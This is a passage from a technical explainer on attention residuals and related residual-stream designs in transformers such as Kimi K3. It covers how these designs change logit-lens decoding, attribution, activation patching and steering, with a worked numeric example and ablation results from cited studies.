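The first attention layer reads only the embeddings, so u₁ depends only on which token is at that position. A later head can therefore copy a token's identity even after other blocks have overwritten it in the stream. If a researcher patches the streams entering layer 10, the old u₁ still reaches the later heads unless the researcher patches it too. Qasim and colleagues' method of rebuilding the key-value cache from each layer's stream would also give the wrong values.

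*Per-layer embeddings*, which Google's Gemma 3n models use, give each layer its own table of token vectors. In simplified form, layer l adds

Pₗ(g(x) ⊙ eₗ(t))

to the stream, where eₗ(t) is the layer's vector for token t, g(x) is a gate computed from the stream, and Pₗ is a matrix that converts the result to the stream's width. The unrolled sum gains one term per layer. Again only the single channel fails, because information about the token keeps entering from outside the stream. If a researcher replaces only the streams, the remaining layers still add vectors for the original words, so a complete patch has to change the tokens as well.

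### How attention residuals set their weights

Attention residuals use the same sum as DenseFormer, but a softmax sets the weights:

zₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢvᵢ, where αₗᵢ = exp(sₗᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₗⱼ) and sₗᵢ = qₗ·RMSNorm(vᵢ)

The vector qₗ is a learned *query*, one for each block. The query is the same for every token, but the weights vary because the outputs it scores do. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a block can give more weight to one source only by giving less to the others. A final query combines the sources in the same way to produce the vector that the model unembeds.

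In the notation of *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), each source vector is both the key that sets its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. RMSNorm removes the vector's length from its score, but the length still scales its contribution to the sum, so a source with a large weight can contribute less than a longer one with a small weight.

All the queries start at zero, so every source gets the same weight. Each block normalises its input, so averaging the sources has the same effect as summing them, and the model initially computes what a pre-LN transformer with the same blocks would. The two differ only once training moves the queries away from zero.

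The Kimi Team proposed the method as a remedy for the dilution of early writes in pre-LN models. In the 16-layer model, it lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. The team takes DenseFormer's result as a sign that the weights have to depend on the input. But when they replaced the queries and keys with fixed learned numbers, the loss was 1.749, so more than half of the gain remained. A designer could therefore use constant coefficients, which are much easier to analyse, and accept a loss 0.012 higher.

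### Two blocks, two sums

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, which are the logits of tokens P, Q and R. The sources so far are the embedding (1, 0, 0), a first write (0, 2, 0) and a second write (0, 0, 1). Block A's query gives them scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39, the weights are 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 for the embedding and 1/9.39 = 0.11 for each write. Block B's query gives scores of 0, 2 and 0.

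| Reader | Weights on the three sources | Vector it reads | Top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any block in a standard model | 1, 1, 1 | (1, 2, 1) | Q |
| Block A | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | (0.79, 0.21, 0.11) | P |
| Block B | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | (0.11, 1.57, 0.11) | Q |

Both inputs are exact weighted sums of the same three vectors, so additivity holds once the analyst freezes the weights. But block B's input is not block A's input plus the newest write, as it would be in a standard model. It can't be computed from block A's input, because that input contains the first write at only a tenth of its size, mixed with the rest, so the model has to store the three vectors separately.

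The Kimi Team describes this with a table of coefficients that has a row for each reading block and a column for each source. In a standard transformer, every entry below the diagonal is one, so each row repeats the previous one and adds an entry, and a single vector can carry everything forward. With n hyper-connection streams, n vectors are enough, but attention residuals in general need all the sources. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the "stream" in this design as a growing cache, which blocks read from by attending and write to by appending.

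Whether a write persists and whether later blocks read it are therefore separate questions. The write stays in the cache unaltered, whereas in an ordinary residual stream a later block can cancel it. But each block weights the write separately, so a write that gets no weight in block 10 can get full weight in block 30.

### Summing within groups

Keeping every output is expensive in large models, so the Kimi Team also propose a cheaper version that divides the network into groups of consecutive blocks. Within a group, the outputs add up as in an ordinary residual stream. When the group ends, its sum becomes a source, and a new sum starts from nothing. A block chooses among the embedding, the finished sums and the unfinished sum of its own group. (The name of this version, Block AttnRes, uses "block" for a whole group.)

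All the writes in a finished group share one weight, so a later block can't separate them. Within a group, layers still add to a running vector, but it holds only the writes since the last boundary. In the pseudocode in *Attention Residuals*, a layer returns a list of finished sums and a partial sum, rather than the single vector per token that a standard layer returns, so a tool that records only the partial sum would miss most of the state.

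The large released models use the grouped version:

- Kimi K3 has 93 layers in eight groups, so a block chooses among at most nine sources, according to Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the extra cost at about 4% in training and 2% in use.
- Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion run on each token. Its report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), specifies groups of eight blocks, or four layers. In preliminary tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the design lowered the loss by about 0.017.

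Both models also combine linear and full attention, and AliceAI-Foundation has expert layers, so an analyst has to deal with several departures from the standard design at once.

Full and grouped attention residuals may use depth differently. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained models of about 400 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower. From 16 to 32 layers, the loss of pre-LN models rose from 2.759 to 2.782, while that of models with full attention residuals fell from 2.751 to 2.718. With grouped attention residuals, the loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and higher at 32 (2.730).

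They also report that, whereas the deep layers of pre-LN models become more alike, the full version's layers keep doing different things. A logit lens relies partly on neighbouring layers being alike, so whether those layers use the same coordinates needs to be tested again in these models.

### What a logit lens can decode

"The stream after block 10" no longer names a vector, so a logit lens needs a new definition. One option is again to set all later writes to zero. The model's output comes from the final query's mixture, Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ over all the sources. Emptying the later sources deletes their terms and multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor, which the final normalisation removes. In the full version, the lens after block l therefore decodes

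α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗvₗ

using the weights of the final query. This is the running total of the final mixture.

However, no block in the middle of the network reads that vector. To find out what block l receives, the analyst has to decode zₗ. In the example, decoding block A's input puts P first and decoding block B's input puts Q first, although both blocks have the same sources. These results show what each block selected, not the model's current prediction, because a block may well select a source that has little to do with the next token.

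In the grouped version, the final query gives an unfinished group's partial sum a different score from the finished sum. The lens therefore has to recompute that score at each depth, and its reading can shift because of the changed weight as well as the newest write.

### Attribution with frozen weights

In direct logit attribution, source i's output vᵢ now contributes αᵢ u·vᵢ/s to a token's logit. Here αᵢ is the source's weight in the final mixture, u is the token's unembedding direction, and s is the frozen final scale. In the grouped version, each write is multiplied by its group's weight.

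The final weights are fairly concentrated. Su trained models with 24 layers and measured the effective number of sources, which equals k when the weight is spread evenly over k of them. At the output, this number was 19.0 out of 49 in the full version and 3.6 out of 9 in the version with eight groups. Many blocks therefore have only a small direct effect on the logits, and most of their influence must pass through other blocks.

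Frozen weights predict the effect of deleting a whole source well. Deleting a source makes the softmax scale up all the others by the same factor, and the reader's normalisation cancels that factor. Subtracting the source's frozen term therefore gives exactly the same normalised input as deleting the source and recomputing the weights. The usual caveat about the frozen scale applies at the output, and the deletion can still change what later blocks write.

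This doesn't extend to a single write within a group. Removing it changes the direction of the group's sum, and with it the score and weight of everything else in the group. Nor does it extend to changing a source instead of deleting it. For a small change δ to source i, the mixture changes by

αᵢδ + αᵢ(vᵢ − z) × (the change in source i's score)

Freezing the weights captures only the first term. Su derives the corresponding split for gradients and calls the second part *routing feedback*. Routing feedback matters most when the source differs a lot from the mixture and the change is in the direction of the reader's query.

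### Patching and steering

In a standard transformer, a patch to the stream before block 10 reaches every later block. When layers choose among earlier outputs, a patch to z₁₀ directly affects only block 10. Block 11 assembles its input from the stored sources, so the patch affects it only through what block 10 wrote. To carry over the complete state, the researcher has to replace every source available at that depth, which in Kimi K3 means up to nine vectors per token.

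Steering has the same limitation. A vector added to one block's input affects that block alone, while a vector added to a stored source reaches every later layer that reads it, each at its own weight. The vector can also change those weights. Suppose a researcher wants to promote P in the example and adds (1, 0, 0) to the second write, making it (1, 0, 1). The altered source now points partly along block A's query, so its score rises from 0 to 1.41 and its weight from 0.11 to 0.33. Block A's input becomes (0.92, 0.16, 0.33), whereas with frozen weights it would have been (0.89, 0.21, 0.11). The vector was meant to promote only P, but it also triples the value for R.

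A researcher can reduce this side effect by removing the part of the steering vector that lies in the span of the queries, as RARE did for the routers of expert layers. Su points out that Kimi K3's 186 queries span at most 186 of the 7,168 dimensions. The rest of the steering vector still lengthens the source, though, which moves its score towards zero.

This design makes it easier to cut the direct connection from one source to one later block, because the researcher only has to set a single weight to zero. In an ordinary transformer, the researcher has to record the source's output and subtract it from the later block's input.

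### Whether the weights reveal information flow

The Kimi Team took the weights that blocks in a 16-layer model give to earlier outputs and averaged them over many tokens. Each block usually gives the most weight to the block just before it. The embedding keeps some weight throughout, especially in attention blocks, and MLPs give more of their weight to recent outputs than attention blocks do. The team suggests that attention routes information across layers while MLPs work locally.

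In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether such weights predict what a model relies on. He used 200 prompts that each list two to four pairs, such as a name and a colour, and then ask which value belongs to one of the names. The model chooses among four answers. To test a source, he set its weight to zero, scaled up the others, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

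He ran the same tests on two models, each with 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters. One was trained with grouped attention residuals from the start. The other was a standard transformer that he loaded into the attention-residual code after training. The standard transformer got 56% of the answers right and the first model got 54%. Guessing would give 25%.

### Why a converted model tells us nothing

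The standard transformer had never learned any queries, so the code set them to zero and added a fixed bonus of 3 to the score of the current group's sum. With S sources, the current one then receives a weight of

e³/(S − 1 + e³)

and the others share the rest equally. This comes to 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight. Averaged over the model's layers, the formula predicts 0.840, and Javadov measured 0.840. The weights of attention blocks and MLPs were also identical to four decimal places.

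A heat map of these weights would appear to show a preference for recent information, but one could draw it without running the model. Weights can describe a model's routing only if the model learned to use them. As expected, dropping the current source in ablations cut accuracy from 56% to 31%, while dropping any other kind of source changed the log-probability by 0.02 or less.

### Three patterns, and a source with no detectable role

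The model trained with attention residuals behaved quite differently. The table shows the average weight on each kind of source at the last token, and how much the log-probability fell without that kind of source.

| Source | Weight in attention blocks | Fall | Weight in MLPs | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older finished groups | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
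| Latest finished group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Attention blocks gave the most weight to older groups but depended more on the current group. MLPs gave the current group well over twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current group. The most recently finished group received about 9% of the weight, and removing it had no detectable effect in either kind of block.

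Javadov then repeated the ablations separately in the first, middle and last thirds of the network. Nearly all of the effect came from three places:

1. MLPs in the first third read the embedding (a fall of 6.38).
2. Attention blocks and MLPs in the first third read the current group (2.32 and 1.12).
3. Attention blocks in the last third read older groups (1.73).

Some of this localisation follows from the design. Older finished groups don't exist until the ninth layer, where the first third ends, so they could hardly have mattered before then. But they were available throughout the middle third, and dropping them there had no effect, so the design alone doesn't explain the late pattern. The early patterns are harder to interpret. Almost all the damage in the converted model also came from the first third, probably because every later layer inherits an early error. But the converted model's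 early MLPs relied on the current source, while the trained model's relied mainly on the embedding, and explaining that difference does require learned routing.

A source's weight might not match its effect. An average over all layers can't show that a source matters only in the first few. The weights also leave out the length of each source vector, so a long vector can dominate a mixture even if its weight is small. Before running ablations, an analyst could correct for length by projecting each weighted source onto the block's input, much as Mickus and colleagues did for BERT.

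The latest finished group may also carry information that other sources can replace. Javadov notes that his ablations test whether the model relies on a route, not whether the route carries information. Removing the latest and older groups together from particular blocks would help to distinguish a route that carries replaceable information from one that carries none.

The specific patterns come from one model trained on one simple task, and another training run could produce different ones. The mismatch between weight and effect is a firmer result, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a connection's weight alone is not a reliable measure of its effect. The weights are still useful for choosing which connections to cut first.

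### Variants that change what the weights mean

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the single softmax over depth with several independent ones, each weighting its own part of the vector. A block can therefore enlarge some coordinates of a write and reduce others, so the write's direction can change from one reader to the next. Hyper-connections and ordinary attention residuals preserve the direction because they scale all the coordinates of a write together. With several heads, virtual weights need a separate coefficient for each part of the vector. When the Kimi Team tried 16 heads in the grouped version, the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752, and they concluded that a relevant output tends to be "relevant as a whole".

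Su's low-rank variant computes the scores from only the last few coordinates of each source, but the mixture still uses all the coordinates. This helps with steering, because adding a vector that is zero in those last few coordinates to a source can't change the mixture weights in blocks that read that source directly. The variant also gives some coordinates a special role by design, whereas the ordinary version, like a standard transformer, has no privileged basis.

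The spread of the weights is also a poor guide to quality in this variant. With eight groups and 64 coordinates for scoring, the effective number of sources at the output rose from 3.6 to 5.5, and the loss fell from 2.974 to 2.945. In the full version, though, the best low-rank model had a narrower spread of final weights than some that did worse.

The most important difference is whether a source holds one block's output or the running sum up to that point. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) compares the two and reports that attention residuals suffer from "routing collapse", in which the largest weight in deep layers falls to about 0.2 because neighbouring sources are so similar. But the version Luo, Cai and Hu tested stores running sums, whereas the Kimi Team's full version stores individual outputs. Luo, Cai and Hu wrote their own implementation because they had no access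 to the original, and at 7.6 billion parameters it did worse than a standard transformer (a perplexity of 18.58 against 17.43). These findings may not apply to Kimi K3 or AliceAI-Foundation.

When the sources are running sums, giving them equal weights favours early content. For example, if the sources are v₀, v₀ + v₁ and v₀ + v₁ + v₂, each with a weight of 1/3, the embedding v₀ gets a coefficient of 1 because it is in all three. The first write, v₁, gets 2/3 and the second, v₂, gets 1/3. To recover a write's coefficient, the analyst has to add up the weights of all the sources that contain it.

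This may affect Javadov's results, because his models come from the same GitHub account as Luo and colleagues' code. His converted model gave 84% of its weight to the current source and still produced nearly the same logits as the original transformer. The current source probably held the full running sum, because this result would be surprising if it held only the last few writes. If the trained model's sources work the same way, the current source also contains the embedding and the older groups. Dropping the embedding would then remove only a separate copy of it, and the four kinds of source would overlap.

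Luo and colleagues' own design brings the running vector back. It keeps an ordinary residual stream x and adds a weighted selection of individual outputs to what each block reads:

zₗ = xₗ + Σᵢ αₗᵢvᵢ

A stored write therefore reaches a block with a coefficient of 1 + αₗᵢ, which is never less than one. The stream is again a plain sum, so an analyst can decode it at any depth as in a standard transformer. At 7.6 billion parameters, the grouped form of this design reached a perplexity of 16.00, lower than both alternatives. But the stored outputs now form a side path, so if a researcher patches only the stream, later blocks still receive the selected outputs from the original run. A complete patch has to replace the stored outputs too.
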